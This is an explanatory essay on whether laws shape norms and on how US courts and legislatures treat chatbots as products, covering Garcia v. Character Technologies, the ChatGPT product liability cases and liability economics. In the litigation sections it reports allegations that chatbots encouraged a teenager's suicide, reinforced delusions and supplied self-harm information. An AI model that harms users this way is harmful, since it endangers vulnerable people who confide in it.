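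The workers faced no new penalty, so incentives cannot explain the shift, but the content of the reports might. A news story about an obscenity case describes the material and perhaps the arguments on each side, and these could persuade a reader whatever the court decided. To rule this out, a researcher would have to give two groups the same story with different verdicts.

*The expressive function of legal norms*, by Engler, Gleue and colleagues, tested whether learning about a law changes people's norms and buying decisions. Germany's Supply Chain Act requires companies to look after human rights and the environment in their supply chains. The researchers told a random group within a representative sample of 1,017 Germans about the Act, then asked everyone to make real decisions about buying socks with a Fair Wear Foundation label certifying that they are sustainable. People who had read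 about the Act knew more about its aims, but they were not willing to pay more for the socks than the others were, and neither their own norms nor their perceptions of other people's norms had changed.

The experiment found no sign that the law strengthened norms, though people with stronger norms on the subject offered more for the socks. A study of this correlation alone might have concluded that the law could raise demand by strengthening norms.

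Like a law that classifies AI systems as products, the Supply Chain Act puts duties on companies and none on customers. A shopper who hears that companies must check their suppliers could reasonably conclude that she no longer has to think about them, and a chatbot user might conclude the same about product safety. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it covered only one law and one kind of purchase.

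### Conduct and small penalties

Fewer studies connect the message of a law to what people do. The usual approach is to find a law whose penalties are too small to matter. Four Swiss cantons once had a legal duty to vote, and in most cases the fine for not voting was less than a dollar. Funk (2007) found that turnout fell when they abolished the duty. Lane and colleagues cite this finding and think it unlikely that people had been voting to avoid the fine. They also cite research finding that a seat-belt law in one American state affected neighbouring states, where it did not apply.

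Neither finding shows that norms were responsible, because nobody measured norms. Swiss citizens may have voted because they thought their neighbours would disapprove if they stayed at home. They may also have felt bound to obey any law, or have stopped voting because they took the law's abolition as a sign that turnout no longer mattered.

Hermstrüwer and Khesali (2025), in *The Democracy Premium in Expressive Law*, come closer to identifying a mechanism. They used a laboratory game in which participants could steal. One group played without a vote, a second voted but never learned the outcome, and a third voted and did learn it. The third group stole less than the other two, even though there was no formal enforcement. Since voting without learning the outcome did not have the same effect, the participants were probably responding to what they had learned about one another.

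A law may also change practice through the people it protects. *Aspirational Laws in Action* (Depoorter and Tontrup, 2023) reports a field experiment on laws that declare rights without enforcing them effectively. Depoorter and Tontrup argue that people who see others violate their rights may demand enforcement, even if the law has not changed public beliefs. A protected AI system would probably need a human to demand enforcement on its behalf.

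Penalties can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in the Israeli city of Haifa, where teachers had to stay behind if parents came late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres, which the researchers picked at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. They dropped the fine after another twelve weeks. The average number of late arrivals per centre each week was as follows:

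| | Weeks 1–4: no fine | Weeks 5–16: fine in six centres | Weeks 17–20: fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and did not return to its old level when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini attribute this to what parents learned from the fine. The contract gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so a parent who was often late might have feared that the centre would expel the child. The fine suggested that nothing worse than a small charge would happen, and parents still believed this after it ended. The paper's title points to a different explanation, the one people usually remember, that the fine turned an imposition on the teacher into a service parents could buy without guilt. Both explanations fit the attendance figures.

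The result has held up in a second field study but not in surveys. Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the design in ten centres and got the managers' permission for another economist to phone them and check. Lateness rose again, most of all in families that had often been late before the fine. However, when other researchers put the day-care situation to people in an online survey, respondents expected to be late less often if there was a fine, and went back to their earlier answers once it was removed. The surveys suggest that fines seldom backfire like this, but they do not refute what happened in the day-care centres, because people may not predict their own behaviour well.

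The day-care fines were also private charges, an extra 10 shekels on the monthly bill, which did not mark parents as wrongdoers the way a criminal conviction would. Lane and colleagues observe that much of the research in which penalties weaken social motives comes from companies and other organisations. Their own experiments, in which legal penalties went along with stronger disapproval, concern governments.

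### Backlash

Some people react to a law by moving further from the values it expresses. Wheaton (2022), in *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash*, studied state Equal Rights Amendments, which declared men and women equal. About half of US states added one to their constitutions, mostly in the 1970s. Even supporters were unsure of their legal effects and often valued them as symbols, so the amendments come closer than most laws to being purely statements of values. About 88% of Americans had heard of the campaign for equal rights amendments.

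Wheaton used difference-in-differences. In an invented example, the share of men who believe in women's equality falls from 60% to 57% in a state that passes an amendment and rises from 60% to 64% in a neighbouring state that does not. The estimated effect is the first change minus the second, −3 − 4 = −7 percentage points. The method assumes that without the amendment, the share would have changed by the same amount in both states.

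Wheaton found that men in states that passed an amendment became sharply less likely to believe in equality, while women became slightly more likely to. The effect did not fade over time. States that passed amendments may have differed from the others in ways he could not observe, but they were probably growing more liberal, which would hide a backlash. He found no difference in trends before the amendments passed, and the result held when he compared counties on either side of a state border and when he looked only at close referendums.

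Wheaton's explanation is that people care about the values of their children and neighbours. When a law moves society away from its opponents' values, they try harder to promote those values, while its supporters can make less effort because the law already promotes theirs. Consistent with this, the backlash was stronger among men with children. Women's entry into paid work and their election to office produced no backlash, so men were apparently reacting to the law and not to social change in general.

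He finds a similar reaction to almost every major US social law of the past half-century, including the legalisation of same-sex marriage. Other evidence on same-sex marriage conflicts with this. Courthouse News reports that the psychologist Eric Hehman and his team analysed about a million responses gathered over 12 years by the website Project Implicit. Anti-gay bias was already falling when states began to legalise same-sex marriage, and it fell about twice as fast afterwards in the states that did so. The team found a backlash only in the 15 states that had not legalised it before the Supreme Court required them to.

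Wheaton used national opinion surveys, while Hehman used data from visitors to a website about bias, who chose to go there and may be unusually willing to change their minds. Hehman's result also depends on when each state acted. A state may have legalised same-sex marriage just as opinion was starting to shift faster, in which case the law would appear to have caused a change that was already under way. The backlash in states that had legalisation imposed on them, however, fits both studies, since those states presumably had the most residents whose values it threatened.

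### When effects appear

People have to notice a law before they can learn anything from it. The amendments and the Supreme Court rulings were front-page news, and the workers in Chen and Yeh's study typed out every word of the reports they read. Few chatbot users will ever hear that a European directive treats software as a product. A statute granting or denying AI personhood would attract more attention, but would also be more likely to provoke people who disagreed with it.

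Laws seem to influence norms more when people are unsure what others think. Britons in lockdown did not know what their neighbours thought about social distancing, and they inferred it from the law. Many people are probably just as unsure what others think about insulting a chatbot or grieving for one, so a law on the subject could have more influence than one on abortion, where most people already have firm opinions. This influence may not last if attitudes to AI become part of people's politics or religion.

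Perceived norms also change more easily than private attitudes, and there is little evidence that changes in either affect behaviour. These limits matter more for how someone treats a chatbot alone at home than for behaviour in public, where people care what others think.

| Law or rule | What moved | What may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking age, age of consent, cash limit (UK) | Perceived norm and private attitude, with the law | A clear line that people seldom cross by accident |
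| Speeding and drink-driving limits (UK) | Perceived norm and private attitude, but less or not detectably | Breaches that seem accidental or hard to measure |
| UK lockdown | Perceived norm, with the law | People had misjudged the existing norm |
| US ruling for same-sex marriage | Perceived norm, with the law; private attitude did not | A prominent ruling that people took as a sign of public opinion |
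| US ruling against abortion rights | Perceived norm, against the law; private attitude hardly did | Wide coverage of opposition |
| US obscenity rulings | Perceived norm and private attitude, with the law; reported conduct did not | Close reading of news about the rulings |
| German Supply Chain Act | Only knowledge of the law | Duties that fall on companies and not on shoppers |
| Swiss duty to vote | Conduct: turnout fell when the duty ended | A duty that mattered despite a tiny fine |
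| Day-care fines in Israel | Conduct, against the rule | A small fixed charge where the consequences had been unclear |
| State Equal Rights Amendments (US) | Men's private attitudes, against the law | A threat to values that people want to pass on |
| State laws on same-sex marriage (US) | Private attitude, with the law | A decision by the state itself and not one imposed on it |

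## How courts and legislatures classify chatbots as products

No statute settles how to classify chatbots, so American courts have had to do it themselves. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida made the best-known attempt in a May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old user, fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after the chatbot urged him to "come home".

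His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, where the founders had developed similar technology. She argued that the app was a defective product, and the company answered that the app was a service. People who sue over a product can rely on strict liability, while those who sue over a service usually have to prove negligence.

The defendants asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case before any evidence came in. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they amount to a plausible legal claim. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others go ahead.

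### A product for some claims

Florida follows section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law by the judges and lawyers of the American Law Institute. Section 402A makes sellers strictly liable for defective products, but it does not define "product" and only gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The third Restatement defines products as tangible goods, plus other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in a similar enough way to tangible goods.

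Florida's Supreme Court decides new kinds of strict liability cases by considering the doctrine's purpose and what other states have done. It used this method to extend strict liability from sellers to companies that lease out defective products. Conway therefore looked at how other courts had treated software and media.

Courts mostly agree that ideas and words are not products. In one case, a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court held that the game was not a product because the harm came from its ideas. Courts disagree about apps and online platforms. A California state court found Facebook closer to a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state allowed product liability claims about particular features of social media.

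Two Florida cases helped Garcia. In the first, a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea it conveyed. The second was a suit against the dating app Grindr over choices such as not checking users' ages and showing the nearest users first. A magistrate judge recommended treating Grindr as a product too, but the parties ended the case before the district judge adopted the recommendation, so it carries less weight.

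Conway held that Character.AI is a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". Because she classified it claim by claim, the same chatbot can be a product for one count of a lawsuit and not for another.

The product label also affected Google, which Garcia alleged had supplied the app's underlying model and computing services. Conway allowed her to sue Google as a component manufacturer, much as someone might sue the maker of a faulty tyre after a car crash. But most of the lawsuit, including the claims for negligence and deceptive trade practices, did not depend on the product label. For negligence, it was enough at this stage that the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk they could control.

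### Design or expression

Conway separated Garcia's complaints about content from those about design. The content complaints concerned the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. The design complaints were that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms, such as stuttering or saying "uhm".

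The missing age check is the clearest design fault, because an engineer could describe and correct it without reading any conversations. A remark about suicide is the clearest case of expression, because it does harm through its meaning. The mannerisms and the missing filter are harder to classify, because a stutter reaches the user as text and a filter for indecent content has to screen what the characters say.

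Conway gave no general test for telling the two groups apart, but her examples fit a distinction between claims about choices the company made in advance for all conversations and claims about a particular message. She also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Much of the content therefore still matters to the case, because a plaintiff who cannot sue over a remark itself may still use it to show what the design led to.

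Any such test is hard to apply to training. Suppose the pharmacy's customer sues because the chatbot told her that two medicines were safe together. Her complaint is about false information, which courts have been reluctant to treat as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to choose which to eat. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass.

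A chatbot that answers questions about medicines resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart. A customer injured by its answer would have the best chance under *Garcia* if she sued over the developer's design choices, such as failing to test the model on drug interactions or to connect it to a reliable database. The developer made these choices for all users, but they injured her only through the sentence she read, so a court could reasonably classify her claim as one about design or one about content.

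### Whether the output is speech

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. Calvert (2025), in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, explains that they relied on users' right to receive speech, which let the court avoid asking whether the chatbot or its creators were speaking.

Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young male customers. But the defendants also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage". They had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects because they communicate ideas, but had not explained how the two were alike. Conway wanted to know whether the chatbot's output was expressive in the same way.

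Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about content moderation. Barrett reasoned that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that favour some position, the algorithm carries out their choice to exclude a message. If they ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what that means, it is less clear that a human has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second case.

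In a footnote, she added that a chatbot is not a person and so the Bill of Rights does not protect it. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this a straw man, because nobody had claimed that the chatbot had rights. The defendants were companies with free-speech rights of their own, and they invoked the rights of their users. Goldman is correct, and the footnote did not affect the result. It also did not address whether a chatbot could have interests that matter.

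Conway only declined to decide that the outputs were protected speech, but some accounts of her order go further. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, summarises it as finding that the outputs are not protected speech because they lack human intention.

### The free-speech objection

Many critics think the judge should have decided whether chatbot output is speech, and in the company's favour. Goldman argues that stringing words together is speech, so one can question only who the speaker is. Calvert had made a similar argument for AEI, a Washington think tank, before the ruling. He wrote that Garcia's suit came down to whether a chatbot's words caused harm, however she framed it. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through devices such as characters and dialogue, and a role-playing chatbot uses both.

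If listeners have rights of their own, the lack of a human speaker may not matter. A reader can learn from a text, or be moved by it, without knowing how it was produced. *The Listener's First Amendment* notes that the order left the company in an odd position. It could assert its users' right to receive speech, but the court would not yet say that there was any speech to receive.

Goldman also rejects the line between design and expression, arguing that an app's design is part of its developer's expression and that nobody can discuss a chatbot's defects without discussing what it says. The mannerisms illustrate his point. A novelist who gives a nervous character a stutter is making an artistic choice, and a court that awarded damages for it would be penalising the novelist for how the character talks. Goldman adds that Conway should have considered *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which an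 Illinois court rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. That court thought "addictive" was mostly another word for engaging, and that expression does not lose protection because it affects people strongly.

Critics also worry that liability would limit everyone else's access to information. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech organisation FIRE, notes that damages suits can threaten First Amendment rights even when no regulator is involved. Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* suggests that such suits could restrict chatbots more than legislation does. Developers who face broad liability for advice would stop their models from discussing risky subjects, including medical and other questions on which users most want help. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that a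 government that controlled AI output could distort how people understand the past and the present.

These arguments are much stronger against some of Garcia's complaints than others. For example, a button for reporting a disturbing conversation does not restrict what any character may say. Goldman's view that the government cannot constitutionally require age checks online has also become harder to defend since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages. The decision did not concern chatbots, but it rules out the broad claim that the First Amendment forbids all online age-check requirements.

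Calling something speech does not always end a lawsuit. AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* points out that someone a chatbot falsely accuses could still sue for defamation, and that the First Amendment does not cover incitement, true threats or obscenity. Telling a lonely teenager to "come home" does not fit easily into any of these categories, so a court that treated those words as speech might well have rejected any claim based on them alone.

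A plaintiff like Garcia therefore faces two obstacles. State product law may exclude her claim because it concerns ideas, and the First Amendment may bar it because it concerns speech. A ruling that the chatbot is a product would remove only the first obstacle.

### What courts have done since

*Garcia* ended before any court resolved these questions. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nobody had proved that the app was defective or that it caused the death. Other courts are free to disagree with Conway's reasoning.

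Lawyers have interpreted the order differently. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* presents it as a change in how the law treats software. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, describes the product question as still open. That is a fair description of American law in general, but not of the order. Conway left the speech question undecided, but she did say that the app was a product for some types of claim.

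An order like this can still affect companies that expect to win. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, observe that a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can demand internal documents about design decisions, testing and risk assessments. The cost and publicity may push a company to settle, in which case no higher court reviews the classification.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated the next large group of cases, twelve suits against OpenAI, under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. The motion for coordination, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases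 Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discusses eight of the cases, five of them over deaths. The name reflects the plaintiffs' allegations. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge but does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

A federal ruling in April 2026 was also procedural. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, OpenAI asked the judge to pause or dismiss the case because a related one was under way in state court. The judge refused because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

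In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the clearest recent decision against the product label, a California court declined to extend product liability to social media platforms. The plaintiffs still won in March 2026, when a jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The case shows that plaintiffs can sometimes win without the product label if they can prove negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should nevertheless recognise addictive features as products.

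Defendants still dispute that chatbots are products. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google asked a court to dismiss a father's suit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are unsuitable for product liability. A chatbot's answers depend on what each user types, while a water heater works much the same way for every owner. But the developer chooses how the chatbot responds to different users, so the variation could itself be part of the design.

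Plaintiffs must prove causation whether a court treats a chatbot as a product or a service. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it. A jury would have to weigh this evidence when deciding causation.

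Governments have found a way to sue chatbot companies without a court deciding whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. This charge applies either way, because a company can deceive customers about a service as easily as about a product.

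Early rulings can also contain remarks about AI that are easy to misread. In a Delaware suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over statements Google's AI generated about him, the judge would not "discount the possibility" that the system could understand its own programming. She declined to reject the allegation at that stage because, she explained, the court had not yet seen any evidence (Claims Journal, 2026). She did not find that the system understands anything.

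### What legislatures would change

A legislature can settle by statute what Conway had to work out from cases about ride-hailing and dating apps. The European Union has gone furthest, with a 2024 directive under which a company can no longer defend itself by saying that software is intangible. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company, so people in a country that misses the deadline would generally have to rely on its older rules until it passes the new ones.

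The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of e-books and media files, from the definition of a product, so not every harmful sentence is a defect. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result under the previous directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

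The pharmacy's customer could argue that her case is different because software produced the bad advice and she is suing over the software. The developer could reply that information had harmed her, as it had the newspaper's reader. The directive helps her somewhat, because it counts a product's ability to learn among the circumstances relevant to whether it is defective. European courts will still have to draw a line much like Conway's, although the First Amendment does not apply there.

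US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers. A claim could rest on careless design, inadequate warnings, breach of an express promise about the system, or a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous. Only the last ground resembles the strict liability that Garcia sought. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027.

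New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 is stricter. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it would give chatbot providers a duty to ensure that using their chatbots does not injure anyone. A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care, and even if it had not supplied the chatbot to the user directly. The bill would cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots, and would also apply to businesses that make someone else's chatbot available. Other provisions would restrict what companies do with chat logs and forbid them to present a chatbot's output as professional advice.

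Read literally, the duty would require an injured user to prove only that using the chatbot caused her injury. She would not have to show what was wrong with the model, which is the hardest part of a design claim. But courts might read the duty more narrowly. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* notes that the bill expressly opens chatbots to product liability claims, which ordinarily require a defect.

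Legislators introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and an Assembly committee approved it two weeks later by five votes to one. It then went to a second committee, and would still need approval from both chambers and the governor. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation on generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harms, but it excuses companies that made reasonable efforts. Legislators therefore choose between strict liability and a standard of care separately from choosing a label.

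| Route | Position in early December 2026 | What the injured person must prove | Must she prove carelessness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability as in *Garcia* | One trial court's ruling; the case settled | A defect in the app's design or warnings, and that it caused her injury | No |
| Negligence as in *K.G.M.* | A jury verdict against two social media companies | A duty of care, a failure to meet it, and that this caused her injury | Yes |
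| EU directive | National laws due by 9 December | A defect, damage and a causal link, with help from disclosure and presumptions | No |
| AI LEAD Act | A bill in Congress | One of the bill's grounds for liability, and that it caused her harm | Depends on the ground |
| New Jersey A5607 | A bill in committee | On a literal reading, that using the chatbot caused her injury | No |

A5607 is based on the "People-First Chatbot" model bill by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a group that campaigns on children and technology. The model bill treats chatbots as products, not people. As a legal argument, this slogan misses the dispute, as Conway's footnote does. Giella notes that companies usually describe their chatbots as services, platforms or tools. They could accept that a chatbot is not a person and still deny that it is a product.

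The slogan is better understood as a message to the public, separable from the bill's legal effects. If New Jersey adopted the same duty without mentioning people, an injured user would have the same claim. A legislature could also declare that chatbots are not people without making anyone liable.

Congress or New Jersey can declare a chatbot a product, but neither American bill could remove the free-speech defence, because a statute cannot place a chatbot's output outside the First Amendment. That defence would probably be a small obstacle for a user who sued under A5607 over a missing age check. A user who sued over a chatbot's answer would have to persuade a court either that the answer is not speech, a question Conway left undecided, or that the Constitution allows liability for it even if it is speech.

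## Whether product liability makes makers more careful

Classifying chatbots as products would help injured users sue developers. Supporters of the classification usually also expect it to lead developers to prevent more injuries. Economists have looked for this incentive effect in other industries for decades.

### What a safeguard is worth to its maker

Suppose a chatbot developer could hire staff to step in whenever its software detects that a user is in danger. The staff would cost $2 million a year and reduce the number of users the chatbot seriously injures from ten a year to four. If each injury does $1 million of harm, the staff would prevent $6 million of harm a year for $2 million.

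Suppose a developer's product causes ten injuries a year, each with damages of $1 million, and that hiring safety staff for $2 million a year would prevent six of them. If the developer owes nothing for injuries and its customers don't know about them, it saves money by not hiring the staff. Under strict liability, it would pay $10 million a year without the staff and $6 million with them ($4 million in damages and $2 million in wages). It would therefore hire them even if no regulator had thought of requiring it.

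Negligence law could have the same result, since a court that knew these figures would probably find the developer careless for not hiring the staff. The two rules differ when the court doesn't know about a precaution. To prove negligence, a user must show what the developer should have done, whereas a developer that pays for every injury has a reason to look for precautions no court would think of.

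Real product liability lies between the two. The developer pays only for injuries that a defect caused, and American courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer one was available at reasonable cost. That is close to asking whether the developer was careless. Reclassifying a chatbot from a service to a product may therefore change the developer's incentives less than the phrase "strict liability" suggests.

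Developers also seldom pay for all the harm they cause. If s is the share they end up paying for, hiring the staff saves money only when

$6 million × s > $2 million

so s must be above one third. Many injured people never sue, and some who do cannot prove that the chatbot was the cause. A developer that pays for only a fifth of the harm would save $1.2 million by hiring the staff, which is less than they cost.

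### What customers and regulators already do

Customers can stop buying a dangerous product. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that the threat of lost sales and safety regulation often leave little for product liability to add. Suppose the injuries would cost the developer $2.5 million a year in cancelled subscriptions, and hiring the staff would prevent this. The developer would hire them even without liability. Lawsuits would then add little except legal bills. On average, victims and companies together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that victims receive.

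Customers react to frightening news. After seven people died from contaminated Tylenol capsules in 1982, the painkiller's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, even though the cars may have had no mechanical fault.

Polinsky and Shavell also review studies of three industries in which lawsuits increased sharply, and none found a measurable gain in safety:

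- Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly than before.
- For cars, a study of deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no detectable effect. Its author, John Graham, also examined five safety problems in detail. He concluded that concern for reputation and pressure from regulators would eventually have led to the same improvements, though lawsuits may have hastened some of them.
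- Suits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s, and the vaccine stayed the same.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Accident rates depend on many things besides lawsuits, and a modest benefit could be too small to see in national totals. The vaccine result may only mean that manufacturers had no safer version ready for the American market. But according to Viscusi, an economist who studies risk, rising liability costs did lead ten of the thirteen companies that made vaccines for five serious childhood diseases to stop production.

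Polinsky and Shavell think product liability is least useful for widely sold products, because the press and regulators watch them closely. This objection is weaker for chatbots than for drugs or aircraft, even though popular chatbots are widely used. No American statute requires chatbots to pass safety trials before release, as the law does for new drugs. Polinsky and Shavell also expect customers to react weakly to harms that are rare, delayed or hard to trace to the product, and a delusion that grows over months of conversation may be all three.

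Polinsky and Shavell accept that companies need more legal pressure to protect people who are not their customers, because those people cannot retaliate by taking their business elsewhere. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the suit over a man who killed his mother, the mother took no part in the conversations that allegedly contributed to her death.

### Users take care too

Compensation can make users less careful. This is a form of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the loss. The effect is hard to measure because a change in liability normally affects makers and users at once.

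A 1994 American law on small aircraft avoided this problem. It ended manufacturers' liability for accidents once an aircraft was more than 18 years old. The manufacturers had designed and sold these planes long before, so they could hardly make them more or less safe in response. Any change in accidents had to come mainly from the planes' owners and pilots.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) used a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003 to compare planes on either side of the 18-year age limit before and after the law, controlling for model, age and year of manufacture. The end of liability reduced the chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74% a year. They also found a fall of about 11% among planes that turned 18 after the law passed, but no such effect when they tested an imaginary law passed in 1987. The published version puts the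 fall at 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution.

Owners retired old planes sooner and flew the rest much less at night, so part of the gain came from less flying. It is still surprising that the right to sue affected pilots, who already had their own lives at stake.

The study does not test whether liability makes manufacturers more careful, because it deliberately holds their designs constant. It is relevant to chatbots because some users can protect themselves. An adult who asks a chatbot about two medicines can check the answer with a pharmacist. But a 14-year-old who has fallen in love with a chatbot character can do much less to protect himself, so moral hazard is a poor reason to deny his family a claim.

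Liability can also affect safety through prices. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) estimates that rising liability costs reduced sales of new small aircraft by 90%. Owners kept flying older planes, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%, and some people bought homebuilt planes, which were more dangerous. These estimates may overstate the effect of liability, since a deep recession hurt sales in the same period. Chatbot users could make a similar switch. If liability led the big companies to raise prices or restrict discussion of risky subjects, some users would download open models that have fewer safeguards and that no company can correct remotely.

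### Safer medical devices, but fewer new ones

The most direct evidence that makers respond to lawsuits comes from medical devices. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They compared the product categories in which a company faced mass litigation with its other categories and its rivals' categories.

During a case, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant became about 40% less likely to seek approval for a new device in the category concerned. Rivals in that category slowed their applications by about half as much. Defendants did not slow down in other categories, and they returned to their old rate about two years after the litigation ended.

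The devices that did appear seem to have been safer. Galasso and Luo found that injuries and deaths made up a smaller share of reported malfunctions, injuries and deaths for devices introduced during or after litigation. Defendants also filed more safety-related patents during the cases. However, the researchers did not know how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per patient. Doctors may also have stopped using these kinds of device on their sickest patients, which would make later devices look safer than they were.

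The study compares companies before and after a lawsuit, so it cannot count the injuries that other companies prevented because they feared being sued. In the deterrence model, preventing those injuries is the main benefit of liability, so the study's results could understate what liability achieves.

Part of the slowdown may have a legal cause. If a company redesigns a device during a lawsuit, the plaintiff may present the new design as proof that the old one was defective. States differ on whether courts may admit this evidence, and lawyers advise companies to think carefully before changing anything. A seven-year delay would be especially serious for chatbots because developers replace their models far more often.

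### Suppliers that walk away

Liability can also lead a company to abandon a market. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint, which contained about five cents' worth of material from the chemical company DuPont. The joints began to break apart, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, thousands of times what it had earned from the joints.

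DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, including heart valves and pacemakers. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, found that patents for implants then fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. They left out jaw and breast implants, the two types involved in the lawsuits, so the fall reflects the effect on the wider industry. American companies also fell behind foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and patenting began to recover gradually four or five years later.

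Galasso and Luo suggest that something similar could happen in AI, where start-ups depend on large suppliers. A start-up that builds a companion app on another company's model may have little money when a user sues, so the plaintiff may try to sue the model's wealthier developer as the maker of a component, as happened to Google in *Garcia*. But a developer is much better placed to prevent harm than DuPont was. DuPont sold a general-purpose plastic and knew little about jaws, whereas a developer trains its model to hold conversations and can monitor or restrict how start-ups use it. An exemption like the 1998 one would therefore reduce safety more in AI.

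Most of the other evidence does not suggest that liability generally discourages innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research and development. The effect was an increase of about 15% at average liability costs and turned negative only at very high costs. Because the study compares different companies at one time, the link may exist only because riskier industries need both more insurance and more research.

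Summarizing a later study for the Cato Institute, Galasso and Luo report that patents for medical instruments fell by roughly 14% where states had capped damages for pain and suffering. Doctors who face smaller claims apparently have less reason to buy equipment that prevents accidents, and inventors then have less reason to develop it. Liability seems to encourage safety research until the cost of lawsuits far exceeds what a company can earn, as it did for DuPont.

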